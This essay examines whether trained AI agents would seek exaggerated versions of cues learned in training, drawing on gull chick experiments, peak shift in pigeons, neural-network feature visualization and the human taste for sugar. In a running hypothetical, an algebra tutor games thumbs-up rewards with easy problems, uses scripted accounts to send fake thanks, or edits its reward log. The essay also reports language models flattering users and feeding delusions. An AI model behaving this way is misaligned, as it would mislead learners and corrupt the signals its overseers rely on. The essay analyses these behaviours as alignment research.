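# Would trained AI agents pursue exaggerated versions of the cues they learned?

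## Exaggerated cues in animals and the prediction about AI

A supernormal stimulus is an altered or artificial version of a natural cue that animals respond to more strongly than the natural cue itself. Biologists who study animal behaviour described the effect around the mid-twentieth century, and researchers have since reported it in birds, fish, frogs, insects and people. Some writers on AI risk use it as a model of how a capable AI agent could go wrong. They argue that training leaves the agent with a preference for things that merely accompanied good performance, and that once it has enough options, it pursues extreme or hollow versions of those things, regardless of what its developers wanted.

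### Gulls, eggs and red feathers

A herring gull chick pecks at the red spot near the tip of its parent's yellow bill, and the parent responds by regurgitating food. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleague Perdeck showed newly hatched chicks slightly different model heads to see how their pecking changed. A head with a long, narrow bill drew more pecks than a normal one, so Hailman included such a bill among his models for another species in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*. The best model, which Tinbergen and Perdeck reported in 1950, was a thin red rod with three white rings near its pointed tip, and it hardly resembled a gull.

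Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, made a similar comparison in a related species. She showed a banded red rod and six card heads, in random order for 30 seconds each, to nine chicks that had hatched in an incubator and never seen a parent. One head was complete. On the others she had removed or swapped the red spot and the gape, the coloured corner of the mouth. The chicks pecked the rod significantly more than any of the heads. The six heads did not differ significantly from one another, but nine chicks are too few to prove that the details of the head make no difference.

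Tinbergen's own reports call for some caution. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of the Leiden biologist Carel ten Cate, recounts how ten Cate obtained Tinbergen's original data sheets, which turned out not to match the published accounts. The mismatch concerns a separate experiment, on the colour of the bill spot, and the result with the rod does not depend on those data. Biologists often cite the colour experiment as proof that chicks prefer red, yet in the original data the chicks pecked more at a black spot. Tinbergen attributed this to having shown the red model more often than the others, and he later adjusted the figures. In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) tested chicks with replicas of the old models. The chicks favoured red when all the colours appeared equally often, but not when red appeared more often than the others. Tinbergen had therefore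 guessed right, although he had described an experiment that he never carried out.

Nesting birds show the same effect with eggs. Ross-Smith lists herring gulls, oystercatchers, greylag geese and pied flycatchers among the species that respond more strongly to eggs of particular sizes or colours than to normal eggs. In the textbook example, an oystercatcher tries to sit on an artificial egg far bigger than its own.

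Exaggerated cues work on animals partly because animals respond to only a small part of a situation. Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, argued that an innate response depends on a few "sign stimuli", and that the animal ignores the rest even when its senses register it. A territorial robin attacks a loose bundle of red breast feathers but not a complete stuffed young robin whose breast is still brown. The cues also add up. A male grayling butterfly chases dark models more than white ones and fluttering models more than gliding ones, and experimenters could make up for the wrong colour with the right movement. When cues combine this way, an object that lacks almost everything else can still draw a stronger response if it has enough of one or two cues.

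Biologists have offered three explanations for why chicks favour this particular rod. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that a chick crouching in the nest sees its parent's bill from underneath, where the red spot looks long and thin, so the rod exaggerates a real view. Ross-Smith found little support for this idea, which does not explain the white bands or why chicks of several species whose parents have no red spot also show supernormal pecking. She found some evidence for a second explanation, that the rod triggers an inborn food preference, because chicks chose food items that were red, thin or striped. She could not rule out a third, that the preference is a by-product of how the chick's nervous system works. Which explanation is right matters for any analogy with AI, because if it is the third, knowing everything that helped the chick's ancestors survive would not have let anyone predict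 the rod.

Two further findings limit what the animal cases can support. First, a preference for exaggerated cues need not extend to ever greater exaggeration. Ross-Smith had to adjust the dimensions of her rod in earlier trials to get the best response. Second, experience can make a crude response more discriminating. In her study, heavier and therefore older chicks, which had spent time with their parents, pecked more at a real gull's head and less at a flat one made of card. Similarly, Tinbergen reported that in a cichlid fish, a male reared alone would court a silvery ball, while males with ordinary experience never courted any model, however accurate.

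The ethologists' definition does not require harm. Contributors to LessWrong, the web forum where much of the argument about AI took shape, define "superstimuli" more narrowly, as modern inventions that satisfy desires better than anything ancestral could and that damage survival, reproduction or other high-level goals. But an agent can respond more strongly to an exaggerated cue without the response doing damage.

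### The same idea in a trained agent

One hypothetical example is a tutoring agent, a language model that teaches algebra to teenagers over chat. At the end of a session the pupil can press a thumbs-up, and the developers convert each thumbs-up into a reward, a number that the training process uses to make the agent's recent behaviour more or less likely in future. Reward is the training criterion, which is what training scores and selects for, as evolution selects for reproductive success. The developers' intended goal is for pupils to learn algebra, which thumbs-ups capture only in part.

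Training changes the agent's policy, the learned rule that turns what it observes into actions. The tutor's policy might respond to a wrong answer with a hint. Many agents also learn a value function, which estimates how good a situation or action is. The tutor's value function might give a high number to a session in which the pupil has just written "oh, I see". The training distribution is the range of situations the system encountered during training. If those were perhaps sessions with thousands of teenagers working from one textbook, a session with an adult in distress at three in the morning would fall outside the distribution.

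Suppose that in training, pupils thanked the tutor warmly only when they had understood something. A tutor that learned to seek warm thanks would then behave exactly like one that learned to seek pupils' understanding, until it met pupils who would thank it for doing their homework. If it then did their homework skilfully, that would be goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only on the training distribution. Warm thanks would be the tutor's learned cue, and an exaggerated cue would be thanks that drew a stronger response from it than any it had met in training.

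With these terms the prediction about AI comes down to four premises.

1. Training selects for behaviour. It scores what the system does, and any inner mechanism that produces high-scoring behaviour passes.
2. The agent ends up valuing cues that went with success in training, in place of the intended goal or alongside it.
3. As the agent gains abilities or the world changes, its options come to include instances of those cues that are stronger than any in training, or that lack what the cue used to signal.
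4. A capable agent finds these instances and prefers them to the ordinary ones.

The agent would then put its effort into exaggerated or empty cues and make less progress on the intended goal, unless something such as reflection or further training corrected this.

The first premise is close to a plain description of machine learning. The second does not follow from it, since a mechanism that passes training might track the intended goal, or might be a bundle of habits with no goal in it. The fourth claims both that an AI agent would prefer an exaggerated cue and that it would search for one, and the gull experiments are evidence about only the first claim. The chicks preferred the rod once it was in front of them, but Tinbergen and Perdeck, not the chicks, had searched for it.

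### From candy bars to superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, set out most of the argument in 2007, in two posts about people. In March, *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* (Yudkowsky, 2007) described a candy bar as "a point in tastespace that wasn't in the training dataset", with more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than any ancestral food. The post was mainly about the market. Yudkowsky reasoned that a company that makes its video game 5 percent more addictive may take half of a competitor's customers, so sellers keep strengthening the lure past the point where it harms the buyer. He saw no equally strong incentive to make food as healthy as it is tasty. In this account, confectioners and game designers search for the exaggerated cues, much as the ethologists did for the gulls. He granted that people can resist temptation through abstract thought,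 but doubted that willpower evolved to resist ancestral temptations would hold against much stronger ones. He gave little evidence, opening with at least three deaths after days of online play and acknowledging that such deaths were still exceptional.

Yudkowsky's November post, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), supplied the first two premises. The title comes from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who held that an organism is better understood as carrying out its adaptations than as pursuing reproductive fitness. Yudkowsky's example is the taste bud, which evolved because ancestors who liked sugar left more offspring. It is a molecular sensor wired to circuitry that makes the organism want more of similar food. Nothing in the sensor refers to offspring, so when conditions change it keeps working as before, just as a Phillips screwdriver does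 not reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw.

Eighteen years later, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned this into a forecast about AI in the fourth chapter of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The chapter's online supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, gives the fullest statement and begins with squirrels, which hoard nuts because they have an urge to. In principle a squirrel could store food as part of a plan to survive the winter and breed in spring, but such planning takes a brain that can represent winter, eating, mating and the links between them. Squirrels had to survive winters long before any such brain existed, and natural selection could produce the urge to hoard in small steps. Yudkowsky and Soares explain taste the same way. A few genes could connect sweetness to an existing reward system,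 while a preference for nutrition itself would have needed genes for the concept, for the link between flavour and health, and for the connection to motivation.

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the argument to AI through gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's parameters little by little to improve its score. They argue that gradient descent, like natural selection, tends to pick up whatever mechanism is easiest to reach and immediately useful, and that the resulting drives diverge from the training criterion when the agent has more intelligence and technology. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares added that this divergence can be nearly invisible beforehand. In his example, an observer of early humans would have seen people eating well, with perhaps a hint of trouble in how eagerly they ate honeycomb.

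Yudkowsky and Soares give flattery as an example from existing systems. Developers reinforced language models for replies that users liked, and the models began to flatter users, in some cases to the point of feeding a user's psychosis. Yudkowsky and Soares interpret this as a basic drive, comparable to the squirrel's urge. The parallel with the candy bar is weaker than it looks, because eating too many candy bars lowers reproductive success, which was the training criterion, whereas flattery raised the models' training score. The flattery shows that the training criterion differed from the intended goal, but not necessarily that the models learned a cue in place of the criterion. A model that kept flattering users even when flattery lowered their approval would be better evidence of that. Soares himself called the classification "a bit of a blurry line", because the training data do not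 distinguish being helpful from getting people to say so.

The interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, objected that newer models behave much better than older ones. Soares answered that two theories predict this improvement. In the first, the models are coming to care about the right things. In the second, they care about odd things that overlap with the right ones during training. Good behaviour in training cannot distinguish the theories, so one has to look at cases where their predictions differ. This reasoning is sound, but the second theory still needs its own evidence. Soares cites bizarre failures, above all chatbots that encourage a deluded user even though the same models, if asked, will recommend sleep. Such failures are consistent with a misplaced drive, but also with patchy training and no underlying drive.

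Yudkowsky and Soares think it fairly likely that a superintelligence would pass through a stage with many shallow, squirrel-like drives, but they call this one possible example of how things could get complicated and go wrong. Their broader claim that trained agents will want strange things does not depend on the prediction about exaggerated cues, and evidence for the broader claim does not necessarily support that prediction.

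### Four outcomes

Discussions of AI "superstimuli" tend to run together four things that the tutoring agent could do.

A trained agent could seek a stronger version of the cue it learned. An AI tutor that wants warm thanks, for example, might learn to get warmer thanks than any pupil gave in training by setting problems that the pupil can already solve and celebrating every answer. The pupils would be real and pleased, but they would learn little. Animal experiments support this outcome most directly. Female widowbirds, for instance, prefer otherwise normal males whose tails an experimenter has lengthened.

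Or the tutor could pursue a detached cue, one that is present without the thing it used to signal. It might open sessions with scripted accounts that send grateful messages, although no one is learning. The robin that attacks a bundle of feathers is responding to a detached cue, and the feathers need not be redder than a real robin's breast. The gull's rod is both exaggerated and detached, since it never produces food. Animals do not always follow a detached cue to the end. Tinbergen described a digger wasp that hunts honeybees in stages, each with its own cue. The wasp will leap on a moving stick that smells of bees but will not sting it, probably because the sting depends on touch. An agent whose behaviour involves several such checks might likewise abandon a detached cue partway.

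Wireheading means acting on one's own reward signal, sensors or evaluator instead of on the world they are meant to measure. The tutor would edit the log that records its thumbs-ups, without any pupil giving thanks, real or scripted. The four premises do not predict this, because an agent that values warm thanks has no reason to want a higher number in a log. Predicting wireheading requires the further assumptions that the agent came to value the reward itself, or its record, and that it can reach the machinery that produces or stores it. Experiments with model birds have no bearing on either assumption. The relevant evidence comes from computer agents that have access to their own reward or its inputs.

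In a caricature, the agent pursues one learned trait so far that it crowds out others that training also favoured. Suppose training rewarded the tutor for encouragement, accuracy and good pacing. The caricature would encourage constantly, let errors stand and never move on to harder material. Its individual messages might be no more encouraging than those it sent in training, because the distortion is in the balance between traits. Ross-Smith raised a similar possibility for gulls. She suggested that bill markings that provoked too much pecking might waste a chick's energy, and that a chick must be able to switch from pecking the bill to pecking the food. She offered this as a conjecture about why gulls' bills do not look more like the rod, and her experiments did not test it. A test for caricature requires a system that was rewarded in training for several traits at once, and a separate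 measurement of each trait.

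## How a learned response can peak outside the training range

Animals that learn to tell a rewarded stimulus from a similar, unrewarded one often respond most to a new stimulus a little beyond the rewarded one. Psychologists call this peak shift. Its cause is easier to study than the cause of the gull chicks' preference for a striped rod, because the experimenter decides what the animal learns and can move the peak by changing the training.

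### Hanson's pigeons and Spence's explanation

Hanson published the classic demonstration in 1959. He rewarded pigeons for responding to green light of 550 nanometres (nm) but not to slightly yellower light of 560 nm, and then showed them other colours. As Livesey and McLaren (2009) recount in *Discrimination and Generalization Along a Simple Dimension*, the birds strongly preferred 540 nm to the rewarded 550 nm, but their responding fell sharply at 530 nm and below. Hanson trained other groups of pigeons with the same rewarded light but different unrewarded ones. The closer the unrewarded light was to 550 nm, the further the peak in responding shifted from 550 nm, as Ghirlanda and Enquist show in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*.

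Stevenson (1966), in *Stimulus generalization*, found a matching shift in the weakest response. Her 24 pigeons learned to respond at 550 nm and not at 574 nm. Birds tested around the rewarded colour responded most at 538 and 544 nm. Birds tested around the unrewarded colour responded least at 586 nm, which she had not used in training.

The psychologist Kenneth Spence had offered an explanation in 1937. An animal that learns to respond to one stimulus also responds to similar ones, but more weakly the more they differ. The curve of response against stimulus is called a generalization gradient. Spence proposed that reward builds a bell-shaped gradient of excitation around the rewarded stimulus, non-reward builds a gradient of inhibition around the unrewarded one, and the animal's response is excitation minus inhibition.

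An example with made-up numbers shows how this moves the peak. The rewarded stimulus is at position 0 and the unrewarded one is at −1. Excitation at position x is exp(−x²/2), and inhibition is 0.6·exp(−(x+1)²/2). For comparison, the last column of the table gives a straight line through the responses at the two trained positions.

| Position x | Excitation | Inhibition | Net response | Straight line |
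|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.14 | 0.36 | −0.23 | −0.62 |
| −1 (unrewarded) | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0 (rewarded) | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 2.52 |

The net response peaks at about 0.70 near x = 0.35, compared with 0.64 at the rewarded stimulus. A small step to the right of the rewarded stimulus reduces inhibition more than excitation, because excitation is nearly flat around its peak while inhibition is still falling steeply. Further right, excitation falls too, and by x = 3 the response is almost zero. The response is lowest near x = −1.8, well beyond the unrewarded stimulus, which reproduces Stevenson's low point. If the unrewarded stimulus is moved away to −3, the peak returns to within 0.02 of the rewarded stimulus, which agrees with what Hanson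 found when he varied the distance.

The example matches Hanson's data only qualitatively. If one unit stands for 10 nm, the peak falls 3.5 nm beyond the rewarded light, and the response is weaker at 540 nm than at 550 nm, the opposite of what the pigeons did. Doubling the width of the curves corrects that order, but the response at 530 nm is then still 0.41, against 0.47 at 550 nm, without the sharp drop Hanson found. Other widths and weights might fit better. Spence's idea explains why the peak should shift and in which direction, but the size of the shift has to be measured.

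### Responses that fall again and responses that keep rising

The straight line in the table matches the bell curves at both trained positions but diverges widely from them farther out. At x = 3, the line gives a response of 2.52, while the bell curves give 0.01. A system that computes a weighted sum of its inputs, which machine-learning researchers call a linear readout, behaves like the line, so its response has no peak. Tests at the two trained positions could not distinguish it from the bell-curve system, even though the bell-curve system has a mild, local preference for exaggeration and the linear system has an unlimited one.

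Animals show both patterns, and Ghirlanda and Enquist explain them with one rule. They describe a stimulus as the list of activity levels that it produces in the receptor cells of a sense organ. The overlap of two stimuli a and b is the sum, over all receptors, of the activity under a times the activity under b, written a·b. If s⁺ is the rewarded stimulus and s⁻ the unrewarded one, the animal's tendency to respond to a new stimulus s follows

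d(s) = s·s⁺ − s·s⁻.

This is a linear readout of the receptors, so d rises at a constant rate along the straight line from s⁻ through s⁺ and beyond, until the receptors reach their maximum. Making a sound louder moves the stimulus along such a line, because the same receptors become more active. In an experiment by Huff and colleagues, cited by Ghirlanda and Enquist, rats learned to respond to noise at 78 decibels and not at 87, or the reverse. In both groups, responding kept rising beyond the rewarded level, in the direction away from the unrewarded one, so the rats rewarded at 78 decibels responded more to even quieter noise.

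Unlike changing loudness, changing the wavelength of a light moves activity from some receptors to others while the total stays about the same, so the stimuli follow a curve through the space of receptor activities. Past a certain point on the curve, the stimuli overlap less with the receptors that the rewarded light activated, and the response drops. The readout is the same as for loudness, and whether it produces a peak depends on the path the test stimuli take through this space. Pure wavelengths shown one at a time stay on the curve, but mixed lights might leave it. Ghirlanda and Enquist propose testing this with two lamps whose total brightness is the same in both training stimuli. The nearest existing evidence comes from ringed plovers, which preferred dummy eggs with black speckles on white to their own brown-speckled ones. This fits a preference for exaggerated contrast with the brown-grey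 nest, but the experimenters tried no other dummies, and Ghirlanda and Enquist call their interpretation provisional.

*A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003), a later review of data from insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, found these two shapes of gradient in both learned and inherited responses. When stimuli differ only in how a constant amount of stimulation is arranged, the strongest response is not much higher than the response to familiar stimuli, but when they differ in intensity, some new stimuli draw a considerably stronger response. The review found no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal stimulation, which psychologists and ethologists had studied under separate names.

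How a trained agent responds to an exaggerated cue depends largely on how it represents that cue. Suppose the algebra tutor's value function represents the warmth of a pupil's thanks by how active certain internal units are. Warmth would then work like loudness, and thanks warmer than any in training would get a higher value than any in training. If unusually effusive thanks instead activated different units, the value could drop, as the pigeons' responding did at 530 nm. The animal data cannot show which of these is true of a given network.

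People can switch from a peak shift to a steadily rising response within an hour. Livesey and McLaren taught 32 Cambridge students to sort two very similar greens with a left or right key, and mixed in an unrelated task so that the students couldn't compare the greens directly. Accuracy reached only about 67 percent. The students then sorted fifteen hues, from greenish yellow to greenish blue, without feedback. At first they were most accurate a few steps beyond the trained greens, as expected from a peak shift, but later in the test accuracy kept rising towards the extremes. In a second experiment, the early peak was related to participants being unable to describe the difference between the greens. Livesey and McLaren infer that people first respond to physical similarity, then switch to a rule once the wider range of colours helps them find one.

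A rule such as "yellower means left" applies best at the extremes, so a system that has learned a rule may keep responding strongly further outside the training range than one that relies on similarity to its training examples. However, the students' accuracy measured how well they classified hues, and nothing suggests that they liked the extreme hues better. Similarly, an agent might be very sure that a message counts as thanks without valuing it more.

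### Artificial networks and their critics

In the 1990s biologists began to ask whether simple artificial networks would show the same bias. Enquist and Arak wanted to explain why females of many species prefer males with extravagant ornaments (*Selection of exaggerated male traits by female aesthetic senses*, 1993). Their network's input represented a male bird with a certain tail length, and the strength of its output represented the female's response, according to Down To Earth's *Turning on the sexually fastidious female*. Enquist and Arak trained the network with a procedure that mimics natural selection. They concluded that any mechanism for recognizing signals has unavoidable biases in its responses, and that these may be enough to drive the evolution of exaggerated male traits. On this view, a female's preference for very long tails need not have helped her ancestors, because it is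 a by-product of the ability to recognize mates.

The zoologists Dawkins and Guilford (1995), in *An exaggerated preference for simple neural network models of signal evolution?*, doubted that such a small model could establish a general principle of perception. They argued that its response to exaggerated signals may not closely parallel peak shift or supernormal responses in animals, and that networks with few units and connections may differ from real recognition systems in important ways. They did not object to more sophisticated networks, which they thought captured known properties of real visual systems.

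In *Modelling Biases and Biasing Models*, Bullock and Cliff (1996) examined a companion study from 1994, in which Enquist and Arak had let coloured patterns evolve together with the networks that recognized them. The patterns became symmetrical and brightly coloured, which Enquist and Arak took as a sign of a hidden preference for symmetry. Bullock and Cliff reproduced the result, then changed one assumption by rotating the patterns in steps of 22.5 degrees instead of quarter turns. The smaller steps are closer to how an eye sees objects. The patterns then evolved towards plain blocks of a single bold colour, so the supposed preference for complex symmetry had come from an unnatural set of training views. Even the bright colours may be partly due to the program, which cut off any mutation that went past the end of the colour scale and so made changes rarer near the ends.

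Bullock and Cliff's criticism does not refute the general claim, since their own networks still favoured bold colours even though nobody had designed them to. But it does show how hard it is to predict which extreme a network will favour. The winning colour depended on the network's random starting state, and some lineages switched from one bold colour to another. The same difficulty applies to predicting which exaggerated cue an AI agent might favour.

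Responses outside the training range can also be high without any contrast between stimuli. Enquist, Arak and colleagues (2002), in *Spectacular phenomena and limits to rationality in genetic and cultural evolution*, simulated a population of "reactors", each with a separately inherited response to every possible appearance of an "actor", so nothing learned about one appearance carried over to another. Reactors did best with an effort of 0.5, while actors gained from any further effort. The population stayed at 0.5 when only one appearance was possible, but actors usually drew more effort when there were several. Selection cannot correct responses to appearances that no actor is using, so those responses drift at random until a mutant actor has an appearance that draws too much effort. Selection then lowers the response to that appearance while others keep drifting. Unlike the simulated reactors,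 a trained network generalizes, but it too has received no correction on inputs that never occurred in training.

### Activation maximization

With an artificial network, researchers can compute which change to an input would raise the response, make the change and repeat, instead of trying out stimuli one by one as Hanson did with his lights. This procedure is known as activation maximization or feature visualization, and Evans (2019) describes it in *Sensory Optimization* for networks that recognize objects in photographs.

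1. Choose a target, such as one artificial neuron or the probability that the network assigns to "dog", and freeze the network's parameters.
2. Start from an image of random noise or from a photograph.
3. Run the image through the network and record the target's activation, a(x), where x is the list of pixel values.
4. Compute the gradient of a(x) with respect to the pixels. For every pixel this gives the amount by which a slight brightening would raise or lower the activation.
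5. Move all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises it, so that the new image is x + η·∇a(x), where η is the step size.
6. Repeat from step 3, often hundreds or thousands of times, usually with a penalty that discourages fine-grained noise.

This method uses the same calculus as training, but it adjusts the image instead of the network's parameters. The target can be any number that a network computes smoothly from its input, even a language model's preference between images.

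The resulting images tend to be simplified, look unlike the training photographs and activate the network intensely. Evans compares them to the superstimuli of animal research. What they show depends on what the network had to distinguish. One standard set of training photographs includes 120 breeds of dog, and when researchers alter a picture to increase the activation of a whole layer in a network trained on that set, dogs appear all over the picture. A network trained on photographs of places produces arches and windows.

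Neuroscientists have applied the same idea to living neurons. In 2019, Walker and colleagues did this with visual neurons in mice, and two other teams (Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo; Ponce and colleagues) did it in monkeys. Researchers usually train a network to predict how the neurons respond, then optimize images on that network. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, cite the studies by Walker's and Bashivan's teams as earlier cases in which optimized images drew stronger responses than natural ones. They add that such work typically uses an image generator to keep the pictures natural-looking, which makes it hard to know whether a face in the result comes from the neurons or from the generator.

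Bladon and Bent optimized still images without a generator. They used TRIBE v2, which predicts brain-scan responses at about 20,000 points on the human cortex from the internal activity of a video network. They froze both networks and optimized each image for 3,000 steps to maximize the average predicted response in a target region, minus the average elsewhere in the cortex and a small penalty on the image's energy. When they didn't subtract the response elsewhere, the images tended to excite many regions at once. For the fusiform face area, a region that responds more to faces than to other objects, all five runs produced images with facial features such as eyes or nose ridges.

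The best of these images had a predicted response of 0.339, compared with 0.080 for a photograph of a face, 0.039 for a line drawing of a face and −0.020 for random noise. The optimized image's predicted response was thus about four times the photograph's. The exact ratio means little, because zero on this scale is the average response. Measured from the response to noise, the ratio is about 3.6. More importantly, Bladon and Bent tested only one photograph, and another face might come much closer. They also made no brain recordings. The image was optimized against a model of the face area, so part of its high score may come from the model's errors. Their colour version scored almost the same, 0.343, but partly because of a fine-grained texture that had nothing to do with faces, and the highest-scoring image was not clearly the most face-like.

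The experiment nevertheless shows that a free search has much more room than a test along one dimension. Hanson could vary only wavelength and found a peak 10 nm away. The optimizer could change thousands of values at once, and it needed to find only one direction in which the predicted response kept rising.

### When training leaves no peak outside

Some kinds of training don't shift the peak. Jenkins and Harrison rewarded pigeons for responding to a 1000-hertz tone but not for responding during silence, and the pigeons responded most at 1000 hertz. Silence is equally unlike every tone, so this training doesn't favour higher or lower tones. The peak shifts along a dimension only if an unrewarded stimulus differs from the rewarded one along that dimension and is fairly close to it.

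Unrewarded examples on both sides of the target also keep the peak there. If the worked example gets a second unrewarded stimulus at +1, with the same inhibition as the one at −1, the response peaks exactly at 0, but its height falls from 0.64 to 0.27. This prevents a shift only along the dimension that the examples cover. In the simulations that Bullock and Cliff repeated, the networks had to reject an all-white and an all-black pattern, so the evolving patterns avoided those two extremes and settled on other bold colours. Similarly, a developer who trains the tutor to distrust gushing thanks would not have dealt with thanks that are unusually long or frequent.

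Saturation, where a response levels off, does not always remove the preference for extreme stimuli. If the response has a hard ceiling, all sufficiently strong stimuli tie and the agent has no reason to prefer the most extreme. But many networks use a smooth squashing function that approaches its limit without reaching it, so the stronger stimulus still ranks first. The logistic function, for example, turns a score of 5 into 0.993 and a score of 10 into 0.99995. An agent that weighs such a small gain against the downsides would have little reason to pursue the extreme, but one that picks the highest number would still choose it. Sometimes the ranking fails near the top of the range. Herring gulls preferred the lighter of two grey dummy eggs, yet did not reliably prefer a white one to darker shades.

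A penalty for excess can turn an endlessly rising response into one with a peak. Subtracting c·x² from the straight line in the table, which rises by 0.63 per unit, gives a response that peaks at x = 0.63/(2c). The peak is at x = 1 when c is 0.315 and at x = 0.1 when c is 3.15. A stronger penalty moves the peak closer to the rewarded stimulus at x = 0 but never onto it, because a penalty of this form has zero slope there, while the line is still rising. Whether the remaining overshoot matters depends on how far the cue can rise before it stops tracking the intended goal.

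As with the gull chicks, none of these animals or networks had to find the stimulus for itself. TRIBE v2 returns a prediction for any image it receives, but it cannot influence which images it receives. If the tutor's policy only reacts to messages as they arrive, its value function could give its highest value to impossibly warm thanks without affecting how the tutor teaches. That value would affect the tutor's behaviour only if the tutor compared the responses it could elicit and acted on the comparison, or if training built habits that produced the same behaviour.

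## What the human taste for sugar shows

People look for food they like, whereas the gull chicks did not look for the striped rod. People refine sugar, keep cattle for milk and adjust recipes until they sell, so food combines an inherited taste with a capable search for things that satisfy it. Yet people don't favour whatever has the most sugar, fat and salt, which shows that this combination does not always lead to the strongest available version of the cue. Yudkowsky had to revise his main example for this reason.

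### Ice cream and honeyed bear fat

For a long time Yudkowsky used ice cream as his example of an exaggerated cue. In one interview he claimed that the ancestral environment contained "nothing with that much sugar, salt, fat combined together as ice cream". A commenter in an online discussion of the interview pointed out that this is false, because anyone who poured honey over animal fat would have had more of each than ice cream contains. The commenter put honey at 82 percent sugar, and animal fat at 100 percent fat with 0.15 percent salt. The table gives the mixtures in percent by weight, assuming honey contains no salt.

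| Food | Sugar | Fat | Salt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical ice cream | 20 | 10 | 0.08 |
| Half honey, half animal fat | 41 | 50 | 0.075 |
| 30% honey, 70% animal fat | 25 | 70 | 0.105 |

The half-and-half mixture has about twice the sugar of ice cream, five times the fat, and nearly the same amount of salt. The fattier mixture has more of all three than ice cream. Our ancestors could sometimes get more salt from sea water or salt deposits.

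Yudkowsky conceded the point. He thought the analogy survived and had perhaps become more meaningful, though harder to explain to a general audience. In his revised version, people came to prefer ice cream, a food that did not exist in the ancestral environment and that lacks the micronutrients that used to accompany calories. It tastes somewhat like things that were once scarce, but its appeal also depends on properties such as being frozen, which have no obvious match in our ancestors' diet. This makes ice cream less of an exaggerated cue and more of a detached one. Some ice creams even replace the sugar with allulose, a sweetener with very few calories. He suggested online pornography as a better example for the original argument.

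The exchange also led to a story that Yudkowsky and Soares use in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An alien who has studied human evolution knows that our taste buds favour fat and sugar, and perhaps also that we crave salt. It predicts that people with technology will eat raw bear fat covered with honey and sprinkled with salt flakes, and does not think of ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that someone who knows how developers trained an AI may similarly still not know what the AI will want.

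### Why more is not always better

Most people like lemonade better with some sugar than with none, but they don't like it best when it's as sweet as syrup. Food scientists call the concentration people like best the "bliss point". A graph of liking against sugar concentration has the same humped shape as the graph of the pigeons' responses to coloured light. In an experiment that the commenter cited to Yudkowsky, people most liked ice cream with about 15 percent sugar and 15 percent fat. That is less sugar than in the typical recipe and far less than in honeyed fat.

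The bliss point for sugar depends on the food's other properties. The same commenter observed that melted ice cream and lukewarm cola taste far too sweet. He guessed that people evolved an aversion to excessive sweetness, and that cold and carbonation keep it from being triggered while the sugar still reaches the bloodstream. Another participant thought that the cold might draw attention away from the sweetness. Neither had tested the idea. But if the first guess is right, a cook who only added sugar would never invent ice cream, because something else, such as the temperature, also has to change before people will tolerate that much sugar.

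Satiety also limits how much people eat of a food they like. The best-known controlled trial of overeating shows that it does so imperfectly. Kevin Hall and colleagues published the trial in 2019, and *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?* (Flynn, Hall and colleagues, 2022) describes its design. Twenty adults with stable weight lived on a ward at the US National Institutes of Health for 28 days. They ate an ultra-processed diet, made up largely of industrial food products, for two weeks and an unprocessed diet for the other two, in random order. The researchers served twice as much food as each person needed and let them eat as much as they wanted. As served, the diets had the same calories, sugar, fibre, sodium and balance of protein, fat and carbohydrate. A later reanalysis, *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, reports that the participants ate alone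 and that the researchers weighed the food to the nearest 0.1 gram before and after each meal.

Participants ate 508 kilocalories (kcal) a day more on the ultra-processed diet and gained an average of 0.9 kg in two weeks. *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing?*, which reports these figures, also notes that participants did not rate the ultra-processed meals as more pleasant. One would expect higher ratings if the food worked as an exaggerated cue, like the gull's rod. The researchers had also matched the diets for sugar, so the ultra-processed menu was not sweeter. Pleasantness ratings may be too crude to capture everything that makes people keep eating, but the trial does not directly support the idea that a stronger taste caused the extra eating.

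Excluding drinks, the ultra-processed meals had an energy density of 1.96 kcal per gram and the unprocessed ones 1.06. Flynn and colleagues examined whether people adjust how much they eat in response to energy density. They analysed 1,519 of the trial's meals, excluding drinks and meals where someone had eaten more than 95 percent of the portion. Up to 1.41 kcal per gram, people ate about the same weight of food whatever its density, so they got more calories from denser meals. Above that, they ate less food as density rose, and their calories per meal fell slightly. In 32,162 meals from the food diaries of British adults, the turning point was 1.75 kcal per gram.

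Flynn and colleagues explain the pattern with two signals. With watery foods, a meal ends mainly because the stomach stretches. With rich foods, the body's detection of fat, carbohydrate and protein matters more, and people also learn to anticipate its effects. At 4 kcal per gram of sugar and 9 per gram of fat, the sugar and fat in typical ice cream provide 1.7 kcal per gram of ice cream, and those in the half-and-half honey mixture provide 6.1. The mixture would therefore be far into the range where people cut their portions, and beyond the range of the British analysis, which left out eating occasions above 4 kcal per gram. Flynn and colleagues acknowledge that deliberate restraint may explain part of the drop. Drinks were excluded, so the result does not cover sugary soda.

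Satiety therefore limits how much rich food people eat, but it does not limit them to what their bodies need. How much they overeat over the years is less clear. *When Ultra-Processed Foods are Eaten* warns against extrapolating from such a short trial to long-term weight. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* describes the eight-week UPDATE trial of 55 overweight or obese adults, in which the ultra-processed and minimally processed diets both followed British healthy-eating guidance. Participants lost weight on both diets, about 1 percent on the ultra-processed one and 2 percent on the minimally processed one.

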